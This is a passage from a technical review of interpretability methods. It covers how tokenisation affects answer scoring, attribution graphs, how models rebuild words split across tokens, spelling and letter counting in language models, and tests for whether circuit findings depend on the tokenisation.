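ln P(answer) = ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ after t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ after t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

The experimenter appends the whole answer to the prompt and runs the model once, which gives all the terms because the model predicts the next token at every position. Comparing two answers generally takes two runs.

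Take the labels "SUPPORTS" and "REFUTES", which Llama-family tokenisers split into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and into "REF" and "UTES". Invented probabilities show how the scores can disagree:

| Label | Probability of each token | First token | Whole label | Average log probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | 0.30, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.57 |
| REFUTES | 0.25, 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.70 |

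"SUPPORTS" has the more probable first token, but "REFUTES" is more probable as a whole label. Averaging over tokens, a common correction for the lower probability of long answers, puts "SUPPORTS" ahead again. That reversal depends on the tokeniser splitting one label into three tokens and the other into two. For a choice between fixed labels, the probability of the whole label is the better measure. If the label could also be the start of a longer word, that probability should be multiplied by the probability that the answer stops there.

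Scoring these labels correctly requires adding log probabilities rather than raw logits. At the first position, both labels are scored by the same softmax, so the denominator cancels when they are compared. At the second, the softmax for "UPPORT" is conditioned on "S" and the one for "UTES" on "REF", so the denominators differ. Attribution therefore needs the probability-weighted baseline at each position before the experimenter adds up the contributions. Keeping the contributions from each position as well as their sum shows whether a component affects the choice of label or only helps to finish its spelling.

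Scoring the full text of an option applies the same calculation to more tokens. Chinchilla 70B answered 68% of MMLU questions correctly when scored by label and 65% when scored by text. The similar scores don't imply that both methods rely on the same circuit, because a model can assign a high probability to "Oxide" without looking up its letter.

### Exact probabilities of characters and bytes

Scoring token by token still assumes that the model writes the answer in one particular tokenisation. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives a method without this assumption. It computes the probability that the model's output begins with a given string, whichever tokens the model uses.

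The method uses the string's *covering*. A token sequence belongs to the covering if its text begins with the string and would no longer reach the end of the string without the last token. For "Hello, worl", the sequence "Hello", "," and " world" qualifies, with the final "d" extending past the end. Every output that begins with the string has exactly one shortest opening that covers it, so adding up the covering counts each output once:

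P(output begins with σ) = Σ p(δ), with the sum running over every token sequence δ in the covering of σ.

The probability of the next character is a ratio of two such sums. For "d" after "Hello, worl", the experimenter divides the total for "Hello, world" by the total for "Hello, worl". In GPT-2, the covering of "Hello, worl" contains 36,608 token sequences, but the one ending in " world" accounts for about 98% of the total.

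This gives sensible results for prompts that end inside a token. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98. If the prompt also contains the following space, the probability of "one" falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The covering of the longer prompt includes the sequence that ends with the single token " one", so the proverb stays likely. Token healing would also work here, but it goes back only one token. GPT-2 splits " worl" into " wor" and "l", and healing removes only the "l". The most likely token beginning with "l" is still "l", and the model goes on to produce "worlwide".

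In the worst case, the size of the covering grows exponentially with the length of the string. Vieira and colleagues therefore keep only the K most probable groups of token sequences after each character, where the members of a group differ only in an unfinished last token. The running time is then proportional to the length of the string. They measured the speed on one L40S graphics processor, in bytes per second:

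| Model | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 115 | 65 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 27 | 3.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 21 | 17 | 2.4 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average error per byte fell from 0.00016 at K = 2 to 0.00004 at K = 8, and larger values of K improved it little. The error is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the method's next-byte prediction at a given K and its prediction at K = 128, and is zero when the two agree. Because the K = 128 prediction is not the exact answer, the error does not capture the effect of sequences dropped even at that setting.

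Non-canonical tokenisations can matter over a long text. On 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.66 bits per byte when only the canonical tokenisation counted, and 0.53 with the new method. The researchers attribute the gap to probability on other tokenisations, some of them more probable than the canonical one. For a short string, the correction may be tiny. "Hello, world" has 78 tokenisations in GPT-2, but the probability is heavily concentrated on the canonical one.

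Other work addresses the same conversion between tokens and text. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a token model has a byte-level counterpart that produces any given text with the same probability. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) deals with the problem in text generation. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) considers alternatives to summing over every tokenisation.

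A character-level score still needs a list of variants. It combines all tokenisations of " D", including a bare space followed by "D", but it leaves out "D" and "(D" because they are different strings. It also counts every output that begins with " D", such as " Dioxide". To measure the label alone, the experimenter has to require that a non-letter character or the end of the text follows it.

For circuit work, the larger difficulty is that each token sequence needs its own run and may have a different number of positions. The gradient has the same form as before:

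∇ ln P(a) = Σ w(δ) ∇ ln p(δ),

where w(δ) is the share of the answer's probability on the sequence δ. If one sequence holds 98%, tracing that sequence alone is reasonable. If two sequences hold half each, the experimenter has two computations to trace, and no single map of positions describes both. The character-level total is therefore most useful as a check on how much probability the traced sequences leave out.

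### Output tokens in attribution graphs

Some newer circuit methods choose the output tokens automatically. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method for drawing an *attribution graph* of how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. The method replaces the MLPs with a trained substitute made of *features*, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. The graph links the prompt's tokens to active features, and those features to output tokens, with each link weighted by its direct linear effect. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does.

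The output tokens are the most probable next tokens, added in order of probability until they total 95%. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of an open-source tool, lists the same threshold as its default, with a maximum of 10 tokens. The method then prunes the graph to the nodes and links that most influence these outputs. With the default settings in *Circuit Tracing*, pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour.

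This rule finds likely variants without a list from the experimenter, but it treats them as separate outputs. In the constructed example, suppose "The" has a probability of 0.19 and all remaining tokens share 0.01. The rule would select "A", " B", " A" and "The", which have a combined probability of 0.96, and would leave out "B", which has 0.03. The graph would then contain two nodes for answer A and one for answer B, and a feature that raised only "B" would have no link to answer B.

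Separate nodes can also make a feature that affects spacing look like one that affects the answer. A feature that raises " A" and lowers "A" would have strong links to both nodes, although it might barely change the probability of A. The experimenter can combine the links using the weights from the log-sum-exp gradient. If the weights are 0.4 for " A" and 0.6 for "A", and the feature's direct links are 1.0 and −0.6 respectively, its combined effect on L(A) is 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.04. The spacing effect is still worth reporting separately.

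A tokeniser can also put several decisions into one output token. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". Their tokeniser marks capitals with a special Caps Lock token, so the "N" is that marker followed by "n", and the rest of the acronym is the single token "dag". The attribution graph has three main paths to this token, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In the acronym study by García-Carrasco and colleagues, GPT-2 wrote each letter as its own token, so the researchers could examine each step separately.

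If the prompt had stopped at the bracket, the next token would presumably have been the Caps Lock marker. Every capitalised acronym would share this marker, so a graph for that position would explain the use of capitals but not the choice of letters. The 95% threshold does not prevent this, because the marker alone could hold nearly all the probability.

### Which score to use

The right score depends on where the probability falls and on what the experimenter wants to explain.

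| Situation | Score | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of each answer's probability is on one token | Logit difference between those tokens | Needs a new check on patched runs |
| Each answer has several single-token variants | Log-sum-exp difference, M | Mixes spacing with content |
| Only the model's choice among fixed labels matters | Highest-ranked label, after summing variants | Hides probability on other tokens |
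| Attribution should explain which label wins | Contribution minus the average over the labels | Misses components that favour labels in general |
| Attribution should explain why the model writes a label at all | Contribution minus the probability-weighted average over the vocabulary | Mixes the choice of format with the choice of label |
| All answers begin with the same space or bracket | Product of probabilities from two runs | Requires patches at two positions |
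| The labels are several tokens long | Sum of log probabilities over the whole label | Generally needs one run per label |
| The prompt ends inside a token, or other tokenisations hold much of the probability | Character-level or byte-level probability | Needs many runs with different positions |
| An attribution graph contains several variants | Links combined with the log-sum-exp weights | May omit variants below the probability threshold |

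## When the input word is itself split

Most circuit studies use words that stay whole or split in a fixed way, but in ordinary text many names, rare words and misspellings are split into several tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokeniser splits into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model has to combine them, a process called *detokenisation*, before it can use the word's meaning. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the model can't represent the whole word until the last piece unless it can guess the word early.

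### How word-joining gets into a task's circuit

Suppose an experimenter studies how a model completes "The capital of [COUNTRY] is". If the country's name takes two tokens, the model needs a head that carries information from the first token to the second. Damaging that head lowers the logit of the correct capital, but so does damaging a component that retrieves capitals, so the drop alone doesn't show which of the two the experimenter has found.

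In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran this task on Llama 2 7B with country names that are normally single tokens. The model named the right capital for 95% of the whole names and 88% of the same names split in two. They then removed the MLP outputs in which they could detect the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers. Accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed randomly chosen MLP outputs. The task depends heavily on these MLPs because they rebuild the country's name, not because they retrieve its capital.

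### Two words that share a piece

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, looked for the components that join the pieces of a split word. They took words that the tokeniser keeps whole, such as "table", and ran the model on both the whole words and artificial splits of them, such as " ta" and "ble". They then measured *canonicity*, the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and at the whole-word token, both taken from the second-to-last layer.

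The model's most likely next token is more often the same as after the whole word when the split has high canonicity. It was the same for 78% of splits in the highest fifth by canonicity and 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, " ad" and "vanced" work almost as well as "advanced", but after " advance" and "d" the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

The researchers then paired a successful split with a failed one that shares one of its two pieces:

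| Shared piece | Successful split (canonicity) | Failed split (canonicity) | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | " po" + "or" (0.91) | " err" + "or" (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | " fo" + "lder" (0.94) | " fo" + "od" (0.51) | 6,254 |

When the input words in two runs share their second piece, any difference at that position must come from what attention brings from the first piece. If they share the first piece instead, attention brings nearly the same information in both runs, so the difference comes from how the model processes the second piece.

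Each patch copies one component's output at the second piece from the successful run into the failed run. If that output carries the word's identity, the run on "error" should move towards "poor". The score is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed),

where each term is the similarity to the whole-word representation of the successful word. In pairs with the same last piece, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at zero) raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful runs averaged 0.91, so the patch closed (0.69 − 0.44)/(0.91 − 0.44) = 53% of the gap. No other single component closed as much. In pairs with the same first piece, the same patch closed only 1%, whereas patching the layer 1 MLP closed 53%.

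Busigin and Pinter conclude that the process has two stages. Attention first carries a weak signal identifying the first piece to the position of a later piece, and the MLP then combines that signal with the later piece. Three heads supply most of the signal. Patching all three closed 39% of the gap, while patching the strongest alone closed 17%.

The attention patch also changed the model's predictions. In the failed runs, the most likely next token matched the one after the successful word in 3.5% of cases. The patch raised this to 27.6%, while a patch from an unrelated word raised it to only 3.9%. The rate for successful splits was 60.4%, so layer 1 attention accounts for much of the difference between failed and successful splits, but not all of it.

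Early attention also carries information between separate words, so the researchers repeated the patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure. This is good evidence that the effect is mostly specific to joining the pieces of a split word. A harder control would use phrases such as "hot dog", whose meaning depends on both words.

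### Longer words and other models

To study splits of up to six tokens, Busigin and Pinter used pairs that differ only in the first piece and patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time. In Llama 2 7B, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words, by layer 5 for three-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Going from two to three tokens therefore adds about three layers, and each further token adds less than one.

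The middle pieces help relay information from the first piece to the last. When the researchers replaced the values at all the middle positions with values from the failed run, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. The tokens at these positions were the same in both runs, so the loss must come from information the middle positions had collected from the first piece. Distance matters as well as length. When only the middle piece of a three-token word differed, layer 3 was deep enough.

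The two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. The table gives the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap.

| Model | Layers in the model | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

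The difference corresponds to how each model represents position. Llama and Gemma encode the distance between two tokens directly in attention, while GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head can find the preceding token more easily when it has the relative distance, but they haven't tested this.

GPT-2 small was not among the twelve models. If it resembles its larger relatives, joining a word's two or three tokens could take about two to four of its 12 layers. So experimenters can't assume that joining is finished after the first layer or two, as it nearly is for two-token words in Llama 2.

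The method also needs a whole-word token as a reference, so it doesn't work on words that the tokeniser always splits, including most of the rare names and technical terms for which detokenisation matters most.

### Earlier evidence for an inner vocabulary

Kaplan and colleagues had already studied naturally split words by taking the vector at a word's last piece and inserting it in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote out the original word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the original word. The researchers conclude that the model has an inner vocabulary that is larger than the tokeniser's but does not include every word.

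Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current and preceding tokens from the residual stream in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last piece of a split word, and also at the end of names such as "Star Wars". The models seem to overwrite the identities of the pieces as they form a representation of the whole word or name.

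This "erasure" is clear on average but is a poor way to identify individual words. Feucht and colleagues used it to list Llama 2's inner vocabulary from 500 Wikipedia articles. Of the sequences they recovered, 44.9% were split words or named entities, but these included fewer than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the recovered sequences were split words or named entities.

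All three studies found that a split word's representation forms at its last piece, starting in early layers. Kaplan and colleagues could decode artificially split words well only from about layer 8, with a peak of over 80% at layer 15, whereas Busigin and Pinter's patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2. These results are compatible because a patch works as soon as the later layers have enough information to complete the word, while decoding works only once the vector resembles the word's own input vector.

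The researchers also disagree about what the MLPs do. Kaplan and colleagues describe them as retrieving stored words. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because canonicity rose smoothly, from 0.78 to 0.95, as they scaled the layer 1 MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, so a stored word vector could produce the same smooth rise, and the result isn't strong evidence against retrieval.

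### Word recovery from single characters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models whole questions split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the residual stream at every position with the vocabulary's input vectors and kept the five best matches. The recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear among these matches. The table shows results on ARC Easy, with the highest score across layers.

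| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Llama recovers more tokens than Qwen but loses far more accuracy, so the score does not predict which model copes best. Timing may be part of the reason, because Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the others much later. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed each word's direction from the residual stream at its characters, starting in an early layer, but changed little when they started in a late layer. Words that Llama recovers late therefore seem to come too late to be useful. Qwen's small loss is harder to explain, but the score may miss words that Qwen represents in some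 other form.

Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers also reduced recovery in all three models. This agrees with Busigin and Pinter's finding that early attention between the pieces starts the process.

In one example, Yang and colleagues asked for the capital of France and blocked attention only among the six letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, while "Rome" rose to 0.17 and "Berlin" to 0.12. The model could still answer with a capital but could no longer identify the country in the question. An experimenter who measured only the logit of "Paris" would have seen a large effect and might have concluded that these attention links retrieve capitals.

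### Letters inside a whole-word token

The opposite problem arises when a question is about letters and the word is a single token. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) examines where models get the letters when they spell such a token. Four models were each given three worked examples and then a token of at least five lower-case letters to spell. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, while Amber 6.7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% correctly.

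The researchers first trained probes to predict each letter from the token's input vector. In the three models with larger vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter with over 80% accuracy but did worse on each later letter. The models spelled the later letters much better than the probes did, so they must either get the information from somewhere else or use information in the vector that the probes could not extract.

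A second set of probes used the residual stream at the position just before each letter of the answer. Their accuracy was moderate in the early layers, usually dipped in the middle and then rose sharply at what the researchers call the "breakthrough" layer, about 45% of the way through Llama 3 8B. In three of the four models, this layer also had the strongest attention to the token being spelled. The breakthrough is where the next letter becomes available at the position where the model has to write it, but the letters may already have been present at the original token's position in earlier layers.

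When a model spells a word with spaces, it writes each letter as a leading-space token, such as " h" rather than "h". To check whether this mattered, Hiraoka and Inui repeated the probing with the format "/h/e/l/l/o/", which avoids these tokens. The breakthrough came at about the same layer and was easier to see, so it doesn't depend on leading-space tokens. However, some tokenisers may merge a slash with the next letter, as they may with an opening bracket.

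### Counting letters

Counting requires a model to combine information about letters, not just reproduce them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested this in Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", followed by a space. The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, and the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1" whatever the word, and Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions did little better.

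Linear probes, trained and tested on different words, found much more information inside the models. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy depended on where the probe looked:

| Position | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the word | Count within that token | Over 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Over 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Below 80% |

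The high accuracy on single tokens is compatible with Hiraoka and Inui's weak results for later letters, because a vector can contain how many times each letter occurs without containing the order of the letters. The result at the end of the word is also compatible with the erasure that Feucht and colleagues found. The model may lose information about which pieces made up a word but keep some information about its spelling.

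The study argues that the models compute the right count and then suppress it. Its evidence comes from using vocabulary projection at intermediate layers to measure

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct count).

In Qwen 2.5 3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points. The last layer's attention heads then added another 9 points and its MLP another 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP accounted for almost all of the effect, about 7.5 points.

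These figures show where the models settle on a wrong answer, but they are weaker evidence that the models had the right answer beforehand. The measurements cover only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive by the end. The gap can also widen because a wrong count gains probability, even if the right one loses none. The probes show that a classifier trained on the residual stream can work out the count, but not that the model itself has done so. Patching adds some support, because restoring the clean value of one late attention head in Qwen 2.5 3B made the right answer less likely.

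### Tokenisation or later processing

Exact letter counting is still possible when a word is split into tokens. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. If a tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the count of "r" is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up.

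The errors also point mostly to later processing. *CharBench* (2025) found that performance on counting tasks correlated strongly with how many times the letter occurs and more weakly with how the tokeniser splits the word. In the counting study, accuracy fell as words took more tokens, but such words also tend to be longer, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the splits.

According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models could count the "r"s in "strawberry" by November 2025, but slight variations such as an extra "r" could still cause errors. This suggests that some models learned the answer to a famous question rather than a general method. Scale may help with part of the problem. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stored information about the word, which does not depend on the prompt, from a later signal that depends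 on the question and grows with model size.

The evidence therefore favours later processing as the more immediate cause of counting failures. The letter information is largely present, but the models fail to combine it or use it in their answers. Tokenisation still makes the task harder, because the model has to learn each token's letters from indirect evidence instead of receiving them as input. Before attributing a counting failure to the tokeniser, an experimenter should check whether the letters are available at the word's position.

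### Separating word-joining from the task's mechanism

The first step is to find the token position where information about the whole word collects. The last piece is the best starting point, but this needs testing. For "Anneke" in the earlier example, which splits into " An" and "neke", the experimenter can patch the residual stream at "neke" one layer at a time, using another two-token name in the corrupted prompt. If patching there restores nearly all of the logit difference at every layer from some point onwards, the later layers can get enough information about the name from that position.

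It is also worth patching the first piece separately, especially in a copying task. To write "Anneke", the model must first produce " An", and the erasure results suggest that this token may be hard to recover from the last piece. A copying head might therefore attend to " An", although a head that uses information about who Anneke is would attend to "neke".

The second step is to run the same task with single-token words. The table shows constructed results for the names task. Each figure is the share of the logit difference that patching one component restores.

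| Component | Single-token names | Two-token names | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early head at the name's last token | 0% | 35% | Joins the pieces |
| Early MLP at the name's last token | 15% | 40% | Processes all names and helps to join pieces |
| Late head at the end of the prompt | 45% | 43% | Copies the name |

The layer alone does not show whether a component is joining the pieces of a word or collecting facts about the subject. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models also collect facts about a subject at its last token in early layers. Models do this for single-token subjects too, so a component that matters only for split words is more likely to be joining pieces. The comparison is imperfect because single-token names tend to be more common. Artificially splitting a single-token name keeps the name constant but gives the model an input it rarely saw in training.

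It also helps to check which wrong answers become more likely after damaging a component. If the model names another country's capital, as in the "France" example, the component probably helps to identify the country. If the model stops naming capitals altogether, the component is more likely to be involved in the task itself or the answer format.

A paper can then report the joining components separately, with their layers and the number of tokens in the words tested. The task's circuit can start from the position and layer where the word is available. Some components, like the MLP in the table, will be both joining components and part of the circuit. For questions about letters, a paper can similarly report separate results for the word's tokens, its last token and the end of the prompt, since the information may be present at only some of these positions.

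## Testing whether a finding depends on the tokenisation

A circuit may describe how a model handles one set of tokens rather than how it does the task. Experimenters can check this by changing the labels or separators, scoring other token variants, splitting the same text into different tokens, or repeating the study on a model with another tokeniser. Changing labels and rescoring take little work. Splitting the text differently requires new runs and remapping the token positions, and using a second model means repeating the whole analysis.

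### Changing the labels or separators

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to "the Nth item in a list" by replacing the labels A to D with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, or with numbers. In other versions, they kept the letters but replaced the line breaks with full stops or semicolons, or removed the prompt's opening sentence.

In each version, they patched the heads' attention at the final position from one question into another. They computed this attention from queries and keys reduced to the three dimensions they had found with the labels A to D. If those dimensions represent list order in general, the patch should move the model towards the first question's answer whatever the labels are.

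Neither changing the separators nor removing the opening sentence made a significant difference. When random capitals replaced A to D as labels, the patch recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The three dimensions therefore seem to represent partly list order and partly something specific to A to D. In head 62 of layer 40, the keys for other labels pointed in nearly the same directions as the keys for A to D but lay closer to the average key, which gave the head a weaker signal for telling labels apart. The researchers suggest that Chinchilla may have seen many lists labelled A, B, C, D and few labelled X, P, B, G. Single capitals are presumably one token each, so this failure concerns which tokens serve as labels, not how the tokeniser splits them.

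The heads contributed nothing when the labels were numbers, but the format and the scoring had changed too. A control could keep the letters and make the other changes, using the labels "A:" to "D:" and the ending "The correct letter is letter". If the heads contributed in that control, the numbers would be the likely cause of the failure. Even then, the failure would be weak evidence about the heads, because Chinchilla did badly on the numbered questions without any patch.

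In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing accuracy first. They turned each question into 12 prompts by combining three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4) with four positions for the right answer. From each of the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, they chose one model that scored more than 20 points above chance. One of their tasks needs no knowledge, because the prompt states that corn is yellow before asking what colour corn is. The model only has to find the label for "yellow". All the models could give the colour as a word, so a wrong label on this task points to a problem with the labels.

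In Olmo 7B Instruct, the layer at which the answer appeared depended on the answer labels. With A/B/C/D, patching the residual stream at the final position changed the answer from layer 24 onwards. When the patch came from a prompt with Q/Z/R/X or O/E/B/P, it clearly promoted the new letter only from layer 29. Olmo also switched from favouring A/B/C/D to favouring the letters in the prompt at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made the same switch at layer 23. With numbered labels, the letters A/B/C/D never received more than negligible probability.

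When the researchers patched from an A/B/C/D prompt into a 1/2/3/4 prompt and kept the right answer in the same position, layer 29 mattered again. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right answer, while layer 29 encodes the token at that position. Prompts that only use the labels A to D could not separate these steps, because the second option is always B.

If the same components have similar effects with the new labels, the finding applies beyond the original tokens. If they don't, the experimenter should check accuracy before drawing a conclusion, because a model that can no longer do the task provides no evidence about how it does the task. If the model still answers correctly but relies on other layers, the original circuit was specific to its labels or left out a step. The new labels must be single tokens in the same format, or the test will also change how the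 text is split into tokens.

### Scoring other variant tokens

An experimenter who scored " A" can repeat the analysis with "A" and see whether the same components rank highest. For direct logit attribution, they can multiply the saved component outputs by different rows of the unembedding matrix, without running the model again. Patching also needs no new runs if all the logits at the final position of each run were saved.

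The table shows a constructed example with three heads that affect answer A but not B. The last column uses the weights from the earlier example, 0.4 for " A" and 0.6 for "A".

| Head | Added to " A" | Added to "A" | Contribution to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.62 |

Head 3 ranks first on " A" and last on "A", while head 2 does the opposite. Scoring only " A" would make head 3 look like the most important of the three, although it contributes least to the answer as a whole. Only head 1's contribution doesn't depend on which token is scored.

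A stable ranking means that the choice of variant did not produce the finding. The ranking may change because a component affects the spacing of the answer, or because it copies a label in one form and leaves a later component to convert it. It may also change because the second variant has almost no probability, so that its logit has little bearing on what the model writes. For this reason, it makes sense to rescore only with variants that hold a noticeable share of the answer's probability.

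The same check works for other choices of score. Wiegreffe and colleagues ranked Olmo's attention heads once by how much they raise the answer labels' logits in total and once by how much they favour one label over another. Largely the same heads stood out both times, which is good evidence that they matter under either measure. The MLPs, however, raised the logits of all the labels but did almost nothing to separate them, so they look important when the score is a single label's logit but unimportant when it is a logit difference.

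Averaging over answers can also hide differences between letters. Most of the Chinchilla MLPs that Lieberum and colleagues examined contributed strongly to one or two letters and did little for the others, or even made them less likely. This was clearest when the researchers measured each letter against the average of all four. A component that favours D could rank high on a dataset where D is often correct and low on one where A is, so researchers should rank components separately for each correct answer.

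### Cutting the same text differently

An experimenter can also give the model a non-canonical tokenisation of the same prompt, for example "Ox" and "ide" in place of a single token "Oxide". The text stays the same, so any change in the result comes from the tokenisation.

Models handle non-canonical tokenisations better than one might expect. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They either split the canonical tokens at random into smaller ones or cut the whole text into single characters.

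| Model | Performance kept, random cuts | Performance kept, characters | MMLU, normal tokens | MMLU, random cuts | MMLU, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% |

Performance generally fell as the pieces became smaller. All three models also lost a larger share of their performance on multiple-choice questions than on short written answers. The researchers suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits from its own normally tokenised words, which a model writing only a letter lacks.

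Using single characters improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on some tasks, from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words for an acronym. The gain in counting is modest, which fits the earlier evidence that later processing causes most counting failures. Accuracy improved far more in arithmetic. Llama's tokeniser splits 8492079913 from the left into "849", "207", "991" and "3". Grouping the digits from the right instead, as "8", "492", "079" and "913", raised accuracy on ten-digit sums and differences from 36.5% to 70.2%. A study of Llama's errors on these problems would therefore largely be a study of its tokenisation.

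English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages. With random cuts, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8% of its performance with normal tokens, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Llama's loss is about twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues found in English, although the benchmarks differ. Losses were largest in languages whose words already take many tokens. Short written answers were also more sensitive than multiple choice, the reverse of the English result, so neither format is reliably safer for this test.

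#### The objection from training data

The main objection to this test is that models train almost entirely on text in its canonical tokenisation. A component might fail on retokenised text because the input is unfamiliar, even if its usual function has nothing to do with tokenisation.

Results from base models, which have had no instruction tuning, support this objection. When Zheng and colleagues gave these models prompts cut into characters, at most 32% of the words the models wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat a re-cut word correctly 90.8% of the time. But when asked which was misspelled, a real misspelling or a correctly spelled word in re-cut form, it was right only 48.2% of the time. The instruction-tuned version was right 55.8% of the time, also close to chance. Both models apparently recognise the re-cut word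 but treat it as a typing error. A circuit traced on re-cut text might therefore include components that handle typing errors.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, provide part of a reply. They compared the residual stream at the end of a programming prompt in its canonical and re-cut forms, using OLMo 2 7B at different stages of training. For each re-cut version, the displacement in a given layer is

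x = h(re-cut) − h(canonical),

where h is the residual stream vector. The average of x over many cuts shows whether cutting the text shifts the vector in a consistent direction, and the variance shows how much the result depends on the particular cut. Both became much smaller during training, though neither disappeared. The model therefore learned to treat different tokenisations of a text as similar without having trained on them.

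The exception was the last layer they measured, where the average displacement grew. This layer differs from the one before it only by a normalisation step, so the growth comes from rescaling, not further processing. The researchers repeated the comparison with typing errors instead of new cuts, and the average displacement followed the same pattern. Typing errors are a useful control in a circuit study too. If they disrupt a component as much as new cuts do, the component may be sensitive to unusual input in general.

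Another reply is that non-canonical tokens also occur outside experiments. Ghosh and Jyothi note that developers sometimes remove or replace parts of a tokeniser after training, which changes the tokens the model receives for the same text. Models also write non-canonical tokens themselves. Zheng and colleagues consider this very unlikely for any given text, but it happens often enough to measure. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) measures its rate in translation, spell checking, rephrasing and maths problems. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* treats such output as a mistake and reports that correcting it makes models better at predicting new text.

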